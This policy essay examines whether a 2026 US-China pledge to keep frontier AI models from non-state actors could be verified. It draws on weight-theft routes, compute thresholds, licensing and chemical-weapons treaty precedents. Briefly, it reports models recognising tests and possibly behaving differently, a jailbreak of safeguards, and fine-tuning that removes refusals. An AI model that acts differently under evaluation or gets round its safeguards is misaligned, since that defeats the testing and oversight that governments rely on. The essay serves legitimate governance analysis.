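# Can a promise to keep frontier AI models out of non-state hands be verified?

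## The promise, and the ways a model can reach non-state hands

On 14 May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a television interview that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful AI models. He was in Beijing, where President Donald Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping. A non-state actor is, roughly, a person or group that acts without a state's lawful authority, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation. Bessent was referring to frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. If two governments exchange such a promise, each will want to know whether the other is keeping it, and verification means gathering evidence on that question.

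Lawder's Reuters report that day helps explain why the announcement came from a finance minister. A new model called Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, had exposed major security flaws in software, and banks were rushing to repair their systems. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt markets. Bessent's department was already working with the eleven largest US banks on the repairs.

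Either Bessent's wording varied or the reporting of it did. In Lawder's account, the protocol would set out best practices to keep bad actors from "exploiting" the models. Semafor quoted Bessent as wanting to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The difference affects what a compliance check has to cover, because a person who rents time on a model can exploit it without ever getting hold of it. Both versions are about best practices, which a government can adopt without promising that they will work, so "promise" overstates what Bessent described.

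The Chinese side said much less. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The ministry gave no details of scope or content. Bessent's account was therefore the only source for the aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. There was a modest precedent for such a dialogue leading to an agreement. The two governments had held one AI dialogue in May 2024, and later that year they agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They had not formally discussed AI risks since.

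Chinese experts shared some of the worry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views aisafetychina summarised, counted the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set conditions that bear on verification. In her view, China would not accept a compliance framework that the United States had defined by itself, and AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. These are not official positions, but they are hard to reconcile with Bessent's remark, in the same May interview, that the United States would put in its own best practices and values and then roll them out to the world.

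### The record from May to November 2026

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner cited a Reuters report that the governments planned to meet before Xi's autumn visit to the United States (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

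The state visit that followed produced the firmest commitments so far. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an item of a few sentences from China's state news agency, reported an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. A White House fact sheet described the same two commitments, using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither Xinhua's item nor Berkowitz's account of the fact sheet mentions non-state actors.

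An incident channel could still serve the May promise. If thieves copied a frontier model from an American company, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing. But the warning would come after the theft, and only if Washington noticed it and chose to report it rather than hide it.

On 10 November, Bessent gave a speech previewing the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had agreed to the channel in September, but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due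 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the November round or said who would staff the channel. China's public summary did not list the work areas that Bessent had named.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions neither non-state actors nor a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November round took place. As of early December, neither government appears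 to have published any text on non-state actors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent also said that day that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If he was right, some capable models had reached the wrong hands while the protocol was still an idea. Nobody has set the capability threshold, the level of ability above which the promise applies, so it is unclear whether those cases would count as a breach.

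### Why a copied model differs from a stolen object

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. A developer starts with roughly random weights and trains the model by adjusting them until it performs well, which typically takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

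Developers handle this file in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers at most remote access, which lets customers send questions and get answers without receiving the file. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them at home or in a rented data centre, and the developer cannot see what they do with them.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry it out of a building in under 15 minutes. Running the model takes more equipment than copying it, but far less than training it. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has just enough memory to hold the weights.

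Theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of plutonium, mainly because copying weights leaves the original unchanged. Their small size matters less, since plutonium is portable too. A nuclear inspector can take a plant's opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is actually there. If the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, something is wrong. This method fails for weights because an audit of the company's holdings gives the same result before and after a theft, and the model still answers customers as usual.

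A copy of a model can also be easily copied again, and using it does not wear it out. Police who seize one drive cannot be sure that it held the only copy. Any traces of copying are in records of who opened the file and how much data left the network, which the party under inspection usually keeps itself.

### Five routes

The simplest route is publication. A developer posts the weights on a public website, usually lawfully, and anyone can download them, including non-state actors. The developer can later take the page down, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

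The weights of a closed model can reach others through theft, leaks or deliberate transfers. An outside hacker or an employee might copy the file, or an official might copy it to arm a friendly militia. The copies are identical in all these cases, although a government that hands over a model has plainly behaved worse than one whose company had its model stolen.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. It requires no access to the stronger model's weights, because the distiller can collect the outputs through an ordinary customer account. The new model's weights are different from the stronger model's.

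A group might also train a powerful model from scratch, in which case no model has left anyone's custody. Most groups can't afford this today, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall as methods and chips improve, so a well-funded group may later be able to train a model that only a few companies can train now.

Finally, a non-state actor can get remote access to a model that someone else runs by using a false name, a stolen account or a reseller that doesn't vet its customers. The weights stay with the operator, which can cut off the user if it notices them but can't take back answers the model has already given.

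Bessent's two phrasings cover different routes. Publication and theft clearly let non-state actors "get a hold of" a model, and remote access clearly does not. Distillation is arguable, since the group holds something derived from the model but not the model itself. If the aim is to stop bad actors from exploiting powerful AI, remote access also counts, and it may be the most common route because it is the cheapest. This broader reading fits the worry about Mythos better, since an attack does a bank much the same harm whether the attacker owns the model or rents it. Under this reading, a government would also take on far more responsibility, because it would have to answer for every customer account at every AI company on its territory.

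The routes also differ in how much a state could have done to prevent them. A state can forbid its companies to publish weights, but it has less control over a skilled foreign intruder, and perhaps none over a group training its own model in a third country.

### What a verifier does

Under a mutual promise, each government must prove that it is keeping its word and check that the other is doing the same. It wants to show that its own models are secure without revealing how they work or where an attacker might get in, but it also wants to see enough to be sure that the other government is not deceiving it. These aims conflict sharply for frontier models, because the most direct evidence about a set of weights is the weights themselves, and giving inspectors a copy would create one more copy to guard.

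Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's own statement of what it holds or does, which inspectors then test. For this promise, the declaration might list every model above the capability threshold, the company that holds it, the sites where copies are stored and the people who have access. Inspectors would test whether the declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

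Suppose a state declares nine copies of three models, spread over four data centres. Inspectors visit all four and find nine copies, each matching its description. They have confirmed that the declaration is correct, at least for the day of the visit. If a tenth copy is on a drive in someone's flat, every line of the declaration is still true, but the promise may already be broken. Inspectors can check correctness by working through the declared copies, but they have no equivalent list for checking completeness.

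Preventing a breach is also different from detecting one. Companies and their governments have to put in place the encryption, guards and isolated networks that prevent copying. A verifier can inspect these measures, and good ones make a leak less likely, but their quality does not show whether a leak has happened.

Detecting a leak of model weights leaves less time to respond than detecting a theft of nuclear material. A thief with stolen plutonium still has to build a bomb, and governments can hope to find him first. A group that obtains a model's weights and already has the chips could run the model the same day. Detection cannot undo the copying, but it can still help to identify the culprit, deter others and warn the likely victims, as the US Treasury did with the banks.

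The deepest difficulty is logical. The promise is that no non-state actor holds a covered model. A single leaked copy would disprove that, once someone found it and traced it to its origin, but confirming it would mean searching every server and disconnected drive in the world, then searching them all again the next day. Arms control treaties often contain negative promises like this, and physical constraints give inspectors some help in verifying them. Plutonium comes from reactors, which are large and few, and a reactor's operating history limits how much it can have produced. There is no such limit on copying a file, so once a developer has trained a model, there could be one copy or a thousand without any change at the place where it was made.

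How easily a verifier can find a copy depends on how the model got out. Published weights are easy to find, since the publisher wants people to find them. A thief who plans to use a model quietly has good reason to keep it off the networks where anyone would search. A search that finds nothing shows only that the places searched held no copy the method could recognise at the time.

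## Writing the commitment so that a breach can be recognised

If a verifier finds a powerful model on a criminal gang's server, whether a state has broken its promise depends on how the promise is worded. The text has to specify which models it covers, who may not have them, what counts as having one, and whether the state must prevent leaks or only try to.

Negotiators could also leave all this open on purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should remain a regular exchange of technical practices, and that the two sides should not bargain over commitments until they trust each other more. That may be the most the two governments can manage. But if they follow this advice, there will be no commitment to breach or verify.

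### Which models the promise covers

The easiest thing to measure is the computation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. An inspector calculates the total by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer used, and the running time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to perform 10²⁴, and two centuries to perform 10²⁶. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ has become a standard trigger for extra government scrutiny.

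The inspector can also check the declared number of operations against the model's size and the amount of training text. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, counting only the weights that the model uses for that token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion such weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A state that declared a tenth of that for a similar model would need to explain the difference.

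Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans, have drafted a treaty based on limits of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would have a lower limit of 10²³. For permitted runs above 10²², developers would need to submit their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Inspectors would use either the raw total or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher, so that developers could not reduce the count by choosing a convenient number format.

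Scher and colleagues would rather have limited abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. That reason is weaker for the promise Bessent described, which covers finished models that can be tested. Their numerical limits also suit that promise poorly. By their estimate, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. A promise to keep all such models from non-state actors would therefore already be broken when it was signed.

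The larger problem with computation is that developers need less of it every year to train a model of the same ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slow end, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the fast end, it would take a little over 13 months. Negotiators who fixed a number in a treaty would not know how soon it would be out of date.

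Users can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation when they run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to the survey *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away may take only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. The survey found no legal threshold that counts the computation used to run a model. One remedy, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to score a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and running computation. That might suit a regulator who can see how a company runs its service, but it suits a rule about custody less well, because the running computation depends on the budget of whoever ends up with the weights, which a verifier would have to guess.

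Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, track ability more closely. But developers can train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and scores from different companies may not be comparable. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most restricted model, gives results on a hacking benchmark for Anthropic's models and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. A footnote explains that each company's score comes from different tasks, so the comparison would be a poor basis for a treaty between two governments.

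The same page shows how quickly a list of named models would go out of date. In a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which the company had offered only to vetted organisations, scored 78.3%. If the promise covered "frontier models" instead, a model would drop out of it when a better one appeared, though it would be no less dangerous than before. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, might never be covered.

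Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to what the governments care about, such as whether a model can break into a bank's systems or help someone make a pathogen. If a model passes such a test, that more or less settles whether it has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts, better software tools or some further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning, a light form of further training, at under 1% of the computation used in the original training. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, found significant rates of such recognition, which the models did not always put into words. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the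 company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but was much less sure of this than with earlier models. A foreign inspector is unlikely to be surer than a developer with full access to its own model.

Negotiators can also leave the important ability off the list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which precautions the company must take for which abilities. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains in a footnote that the policy did not require this decision. Two governments with the same gap in their agreed list would have had to reopen negotiations.

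Shared tests also raise a diplomatic difficulty. A good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, so neither side will want to show the other its best questions. Counting operations is at least neutral, whereas if American companies wrote the tests, China could raise Cai Cuihong's objection that the United States had defined the rules by itself.

A sensible draft would use both measures. States would declare and test every model above a fairly low level of computation, and the tests would decide which of those models the promise covered. The testers would switch off the safeguards and spend an agreed budget trying to improve the model before scoring it. The drafters would have to cap that budget, because with enough further training almost any strong general model could become dangerous. Barnett also counts models that someone could modify into harmful ones as catastrophically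 dangerous. This is reasonable for someone who wants to stop training early, but as a legal definition it doesn't make clear which models are covered.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A state could submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests a check that would not require the developer to hand over the model's weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its contents from everyone, including the machine's owner.

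The developer would load the weights into this sealed area. The processor would compute a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. The testers would see the fingerprint and the test results but never the weights. Later, the machines that serve customers would produce signed fingerprints in the same way, and a matching string would mean that the file is the same one that was tested.

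Scher and Thiergart warn that a well-resourced state might be able to extract the secret key from existing chips and sign whatever it liked. They expect that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for immature technology. Even a perfect match covers only the machines that report, so a stronger model could be running on others. Developers also often update their models, which changes the fingerprint each time. The agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test, or the first routine update would look like a breach.

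Matching files can also behave very differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When they flag a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. An inspector who tested only the public service would have badly underrated what the weights can do. The score without safeguards is what matters for a promise about custody, because a thief who copies the weights can leave the classifiers behind.

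### Who counts as a non-state actor

A literal ban on possession by non-state actors would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and most of their Chinese competitors, because nearly all frontier developers are private companies. Older treaties could use literal wording. Under the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, states "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity". But private companies usually have a frontier AI model first, and the state may have no copy to transfer.

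Diplomats tend to avoid defining "non-state" by talking about bad actors instead. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI, Chan is concerned with individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups". Everyone can agree that such people should not have the models, but an inspector has no record to check that would show who is malicious. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, points out that companies, research communities and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use. A better test is whether the holder acts under a state's lawful authority, as in Security Council Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, though someone still has to decide what gives an AI company that authority.

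The drafters could exempt AI companies as a class. This would be easy to negotiate, since neither government would have to interfere with its own industry, but it would leave the verifier with little to check. A gang could register a company and call itself a developer. The exemption would also impose no duties, so a legitimate company could keep its weights on an unprotected server and still comply.

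Under licensing, each government would name the companies that may hold covered models and set conditions for them. Anyone else with a copy would be an unauthorised holder. The verifier could then compare the list with what inspectors find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* makes a related proposal that only developers that accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, with access to the newest chips as their reward.

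A government could exploit licensing by granting a licence to a front company for a militia it supports. Each side would therefore need to see the other's list of licence holders and have some right to object to a name, or at least to ask about it. The licence should also cover companies that store weights for a developer, such as cloud providers. It should cover employees only while they are doing their jobs, so that an engineer who takes the weights home counts as a non-state actor. The word "non-state" means very little without such a list, but I expect both governments to resist publishing one.

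### Whether using a model counts as having it

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show why the definition of possession matters. The company gave selected organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, but kept the weights under its control. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners.

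If possession means holding the weights, none of these customers possessed a model, and the verifier can concentrate on files and the people who can copy them. But the state would not be in breach if a gang rented Mythos 5 under a false name, even if the gang used it to rob banks. If any access counts as possession, the release of Fable 5 was a breach, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the model's reach at hundreds of millions of people. No government that wants an AI industry would sign a commitment that ruled out such releases.

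The drafters could instead forbid access to the dangerous abilities. Offering Mythos 5 to strangers would then be a breach, and offering Fable 5 would be allowed while its safeguards held. This rule fits the purpose best, but the verifier would have to judge how well safeguards work. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. It replied that the technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. A government and a company in its own country disagreed about the safeguards even after thousands of hours of testing, so two rival governments would probably be no more likely to agree.

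The order is also evidence of what the United States counts as access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model and warned that companies might have to block remote requests as well as direct logins. So the United States has already treated remote use as something it can control like an export. But the order restricted access by nationality, so it shut out a French government laboratory but not an American criminal. A rule against access by non-state actors would do nearly the opposite.

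Anthropic could not readily separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 and let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. By November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations through verification programmes. It was also offering the same underlying model to the public, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

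Two separate duties would be easier to verify than one broad definition of possession. One would cover custody of the weights, and the other would require companies to vet anyone who gets a covered model without safeguards and to keep records that an inspector can sample. Anthropic already keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default, but an inspector who came twice a year would miss most of it. The agreement would therefore need a longer retention period, and customers with secrets would object.

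### Whether the state must succeed or only try

A state can promise a result, namely that no non-state actor will get a covered model, or it can promise due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably available to it. In international law, a state that owes due diligence is not responsible merely because the harm happened. The International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide this way in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, and held that what a state must do depends partly on how much influence it has over the people concerned.

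A guarantee of result makes a breach easy to recognise once someone has found a leaked copy and traced it, but until then the verifier can say almost nothing about compliance. The guarantee also gives a government that discovers a theft a strong reason to keep quiet, which would undermine the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open. It can also produce absurd outcomes, because if Chinese hackers stole an American model and sold it to a gang, the United States would be in breach of its promise to China.

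Anthropic similarly argued in its June statement that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and it was discussing safeguards rather than theft. Still, no developer has shown that it can prevent every jailbreak, and a state could not keep a promise to prevent them all.

Due diligence gives inspectors something to examine even if no leak has occurred. Its weakness is the word "reasonable", which two rivals will read differently. In the same judgment, the court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. Under that rule, careless security would not be a breach until a copy leaked, and a leaked copy is what the verifier is most likely to miss. The drafters can avoid this problem by making each measure a separate duty, such as encrypting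 the weights, logging every access and reporting a suspected theft within 72 hours, so that a missing log is a breach even if nobody has stolen anything.

The MIRI draft contains both standards. States may not permit any entity in their jurisdiction to exceed the training limits, but they need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice people assembling clusters from loose chips. Scher and colleagues accepted the weaker standard for loose chips partly because they did not expect many to remain once states had counted the large clusters. A promise about non-state actors could also use both standards. A government controls its own gifts and licences, so it can guarantee that it will not hand a covered model to a militia, but it can promise only specified precautions against theft.

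### Four models under five rules

Consider four hypothetical models. Alder is a general model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is good at everything, including hacking. Birch is a hacking specialist that an efficient developer trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it is mediocre at most other tasks. Cedar was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and failed the hacking test at release, so its developer lawfully published the weights. Five months later, a group in a third country trained it for another 5 × 10²² FLOP, about five weeks on sixteen H100s, and it then passed the test. Damson is a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cannot hack anything.

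| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Damson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught needlessly |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught needlessly |
| High score on a general benchmark | Caught | Missed | Missed | Not caught |
| Hacking test at release | Caught | Caught | Missed | Not caught |
| Hacking test after experts try to improve the model | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the experts are good enough | Not caught |

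The 10²⁴ rule covers every dangerous model here, but it would also cover dozens of harmless ones, and a more efficient successor to Birch would fall below the threshold within a few years. The last rule works best, but it requires testers who have the weights or something close to them, and who are at least as skilled as the people who will later try to improve the model. If the testers had been given 1% of the computation used in Cedar's original training, they would have had four times as much as the outside group used.

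The remaining choices matter even when the threshold works. If a gang uses a false name to rent Alder from the licensed company that holds it, the state has kept a promise about weights but may have broken one about access, depending on how well the company vetted its customers. In the harder case of Cedar, a guarantee of result puts the state that allowed publication in breach five months later, because of work by strangers abroad, when the file can no longer be recalled. Under due diligence, whether the state is in breach depends on whether it made the developer try to improve Cedar before publishing it, which an inspector can check from the test records.

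## Checking that a state controls its own companies

If the promise is a set of specific duties, a state keeps it mainly by regulating its own companies. It has to pass a law, give an agency the power to enforce it, license the developers that hold covered models, inspect those developers, and prosecute people who break the rules. A foreign verifier can check some of this without access to any model.

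The published law is the easiest thing to check, but it proves the least, because a government can pass a strict law and not enforce it. An agency's staff and budget show whether it could enforce the law. Licences and inspection reports show whether it does, but governments often keep them confidential. Prosecutions are usually public but hard to interpret, because a lack of them could mean either that companies are complying or that the police aren't investigating.

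The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for checking all this from outside. It has been in force since 1997, and its 193 member states have agreed to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, inspect private factories.

### How the convention reaches private industry

The convention bans chemical weapons, which it defines by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as making medicines, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules determine which sites a state must declare and which of those inspectors may visit routinely, but they do not limit the ban.

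| Category | Examples | A site's yearly amount that triggers declaration | Amount that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | More than 100 grams for a research or medical laboratory | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 tonne for most, less for the most toxic | Ten times the declaration amount |
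| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes at one plant for some riskier types | 200 tonnes |

Each company reports to a national authority, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. The OPCW chooses which sites to visit. It gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for a site in the two lower categories. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records and equipment with the declaration, and look for signs that anyone has made a Schedule 1 chemical there.

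The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections in each year from 2016 to 2019, 169 of them at plants making other organic chemicals. Members had declared around 5,000 sites open to inspection, so at that rate an average site would wait about 20 years for a visit. Under the treaty, no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year in the two lower categories, however large its chemical industry.

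The system has worked well for the weapons that governments declared. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of these weapons, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction.

Thiodiglycol is one chemical step from sulfur mustard. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that uses 900 kilograms a year does not have to declare it, although that could yield more than a tonne of mustard. The drafters accepted this because they were mainly worried about armies, which need far more. A treaty on AI models could not have a similar exemption for small quantities, because even a single copy would be a breach.

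The lists also change slowly, and a list of AI models that changed at that pace would be useless. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury. That was the first addition to any of the lists in the 22 years they had been in force.

The convention provides challenge inspections for sites outside the routine system. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter, and it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter.

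No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that an inspection would expose their intelligence sources, or that finding nothing would clear a guilty state. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some violations, but there is no way to tell because the procedure has never been used. For model weights, the delay before inspectors gain access would be a serious weakness. A plant that has made nerve agent can hold traces in its pipes and soil for a long time, but a developer with 108 hours' warning could move a terabyte file hundreds of times and wipe the original drives.

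### The duty to bind private persons

Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. The law must also cover the member's citizens abroad. Each member must name a national authority and tell the OPCW what measures it has taken.

Many members were slow to comply. By around 2020, after more than two decades, about four in five had reported passing at least some of the required laws, but only about three in five had laws covering all the measures that the OPCW's secretariat treats as basic. This is a modest record for a duty that a government can meet with a vote in parliament. The record is still useful, because the OPCW knows which countries have gaps and can offer to help them draft the missing laws.

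Court cases can show how such a law works. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, under the US implementing statute. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014 because it did not think Congress had meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault. A foreign government could learn from the judgment that American prosecutors would charge private individuals under the statute, and roughly where its limits lay.

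The same statute shows how a government can take back part of a promise. Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. Congress would probably want similar exceptions for AI companies, and China could not tell from a refusal on those grounds whether the company was hiding a breach or a trade secret.

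### Two groups that made chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with wealthy members and trained chemists, made sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. It used the gas to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The convention was not yet in force, but the attacks can be used to test what it could have done.

Routine inspections would probably not have helped. Aum bought its ingredients through front companies and would almost certainly not have declared its sarin plant. One ingredient, phosphorus trichloride, is now in Schedule 3. States must declare how much of a Schedule 3 chemical they produce, import and export, but a domestic customer who only uses it does not have to declare anything.

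The duty to legislate might have helped a great deal. Police found chemical traces of sarin near the compound in late 1994, months before the Tokyo attack, but making sarin was not itself a crime in Japan until parliament made it one in April 1995. An earlier law would have given the police grounds to search the compound, although they would still have had to be willing to use it against a registered religious organisation.

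In August 2015, the Islamic State fired shells filled with sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea. The group also made mustard in Iraq. Both countries belonged to the treaty, which Syria had joined in 2013. OPCW investigators confirmed from medical evidence and interviews that people in Marea had been exposed to mustard, and a year later a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Islamic State. Neither government could have enforced a law in the territory that the group held.

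The United States and China control their own territory, so Aum is the better comparison for a frontier model. The law matters most when police already suspect someone and need the power to act. If a company's engineer is offering weights for sale, police should be able to step in before a buyer attacks a bank. The Islamic State case shows how an investigation can work after an attack, but that investigation depended on physical evidence. Mustard gas leaves recognisable injuries, while a computer break-in may leave no evidence of which model the attacker used.

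### Duties without compulsory inspection

The Security Council imposed a broader duty to legislate after the exposure of a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s for Pakistan's bomb programme, and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 American and allied agencies diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts on board. A Malaysian company had made the parts, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing. Khan had also used suppliers in several other countries where export laws were weak.

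The network also traded information. Investigators found designs for a compact nuclear warhead on computers belonging to a family of Swiss engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could establish whether other copies existed. Better laws might have stopped the sales, but they could not have helped anyone determine whether copies remained, which is what a verifier of AI weights would need to know.

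In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it bound every state immediately, without ratification. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also account for and protect related materials and control their export.

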